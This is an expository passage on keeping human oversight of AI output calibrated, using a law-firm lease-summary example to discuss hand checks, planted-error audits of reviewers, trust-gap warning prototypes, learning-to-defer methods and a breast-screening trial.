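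Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. If Weber summarises a random one in ten German leases by hand before opening the model's version, Weber gets practice, the comparison serves as a random check, and the finished summary becomes a probe task for the next update. For 200 leases, this would mean 20 summaries at 20 minutes each, or less than seven hours of work. Weber's summaries may also contain mistakes, so the two lawyers should settle any disagreement with Weber or the model by checking the lease.

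Another suggestion is to plant known errors in the model's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. Suppose Shah normally catches 90% of errors, and Novak plants 20 over a few months. If Novak treats five or more misses as a warning, the test will detect a decline to 60% about 95% of the time and give a false alarm about 4% of the time. The planted errors have to be as subtle as the model's own, and someone must remove any that Shah misses before the summary reaches a client. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge staff. Expecting that would give Shah a reason to flag everything, which would make the flags useless.

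### Tracking trust while people work

Software could do some of the comparing between beliefs and performance. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a prototype chatbot that keeps two running scores between 0 and 1, for how much the user trusts the system and for how trustworthy the system currently is. It then calculates

gap = estimated human trust − estimated trustworthiness

A gap above a set threshold counts as over-trust, and the user sees a warning to verify the output. A gap equally far below zero counts as under-trust. The trust score depends mostly on whether the user accepted the last answer and partly on the user's own ratings.

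Fifteen people used the prototype for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. A hidden researcher planted flaws in some answers and rated how serious they were. Those ratings, rather than any measurement by the system, lowered the trustworthiness score on the user's screen. After 16 of 25 such drops, the user's trust score did not change. When the standard warning appeared alone, the trust score stayed the same in 21 of the 26 steps where the user trusted the system too much. The study had no comparison group, and users may have been right to ignore some of the flaws, but the result gives a team little reason to expect a dashboard alone to update anyone's map.

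The prototype also made a mistake that overseers make, judging trustworthiness by results on a different kind of task. Its trustworthiness score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general-knowledge benchmark. Users' trust scores started between 0.540 and 0.746, so the software classified all 15 users as trusting it too little before they had seen any answers. Ding and colleagues conclude that the starting score should come from evidence on the same kind of task, or that the system should give no verdict until it has such evidence.

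The thresholds also caused problems. The researchers made the system most sensitive for legal work, where they considered the risk highest, but it detected mismatches least often there because the gaps happened to be smaller. Overall, it would have called for action on 103 of the 144 steps, and people soon learn to ignore an alarm that sounds that often. The gap also can't show whether the person or the trustworthiness score is wrong. A version that helped the lawyers would need a separate score for each region, based on probe results, so the lawyers would still have to keep the records.

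### Letting software choose what people see

In a rival approach called *learning to defer*, software, not the overseers, decides whether the model or a person answers each case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduced a widely used method that trains a classifier, which answers cases, together with a "rejector", which hands them to a person. The training data contain past inputs, the correct answers and an expert's answers. For each past case, training raises the score of the correct answer and, if the expert was right, also raises the score of an extra option, "defer". On a new case, the system chooses the option with the highest score.

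With enough data, this approaches the best possible rule, which *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) derives. The software should defer when

P(person is right) > P(model's best answer is right)

Suppose the model has an 80% chance of classifying a German break clause correctly, Weber has a 95% chance and Shah has a 60% chance. The case should go to Weber, but if Weber is away, the model should classify it. An overseer who knew only that the model was weak on break clauses might have passed the case to Shah, who is more likely to get it wrong. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) extends the method to teams, assigning each case to the model or one of several people and limiting how many cases each person receives.

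Most versions assume the person's skill never changes. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose ability to recognise healthy scans fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They gave the rejector a memory of whether the expert's recent answers had been right, and tested it on small photographs with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real people. This raised the joint accuracy of model and expert by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over the standard method. The gains were similar when they replayed the real people's answers, although the smallest could have been chance. Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of the decline, and feedback on recent answers mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern.

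This method tracks changes in the person while the model stays the same. A model update creates the reverse problem. After an update, the lawyers could run the new version on all their old cases and retrain the rejector, since the correct answers and their own past answers would still be valid. But Mou and colleagues point out that the software still learns whether a person is right only from the cases it hands over, so if it rarely defers to Weber, it can't detect that Weber has improved. Similarly, the team that stopped giving German leases to the model couldn't tell whether the model had improved on them. In both cases, the remedy is to deliberately send a few cases to the person or model that wouldn't normally get them.

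Experiments with real people are fewer and show complications. *Improving Learning-to-Defer Algorithms Through Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that tailoring the software to individual experts did not consistently help real experts. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people classified 61.9% of deferred images correctly when they knew that the AI had passed them on, compared with 58.4% when they knew nothing about the AI. Perhaps those who knew concentrated harder because they expected difficult images.

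*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that deferral software tends to hand over the kinds of case that were rare in its training data. In a chest X-ray test, software that deferred about 10% of scans overall handed over 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class. The researchers then had 226 people sort 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth, without feedback. People who saw mostly smooth galaxies classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, against 72% for people who saw an even mix. After giving the same answer many times in a row, they seem to have become suspicious and switched when they shouldn't have. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, but the main result contradicts the assumption that a person's accuracy doesn't depend on which cases the software sends them. A lawyer who receives only faulty summaries may similarly start to doubt that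 they are all faulty.

The strongest evidence that people can safely share work with AI comes from a large trial that used a different design. Sánchez's medical review describes a Swedish breast-screening trial with nearly 106,000 women. AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which would have shown whether the new arrangement missed more of them. They found no more than under standard reading. Most teams have no such count, so they need to randomly check work that nobody reviewed.

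Learning to defer suits work with many similar cases and answers that eventually become known. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) identifies the need for data on both people's answers and the correct answers as one of two main obstacles. Mou and colleagues had 50,000 labelled photographs. If the three lawyers each answered just 30 questions in each of ten regions, at 20 minutes a question, they would spend 300 hours in total to produce 900 answers.

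The software also leaves most of the judgments that a map requires to the lawyers, who have to decide what counts as a correct answer, how much worse one error is than another, and whether a new kind of lease resembles anything in the records. If Germany changes its tenancy law, the software will keep sending out cases based on the old answers until Weber notices that those answers are no longer right.
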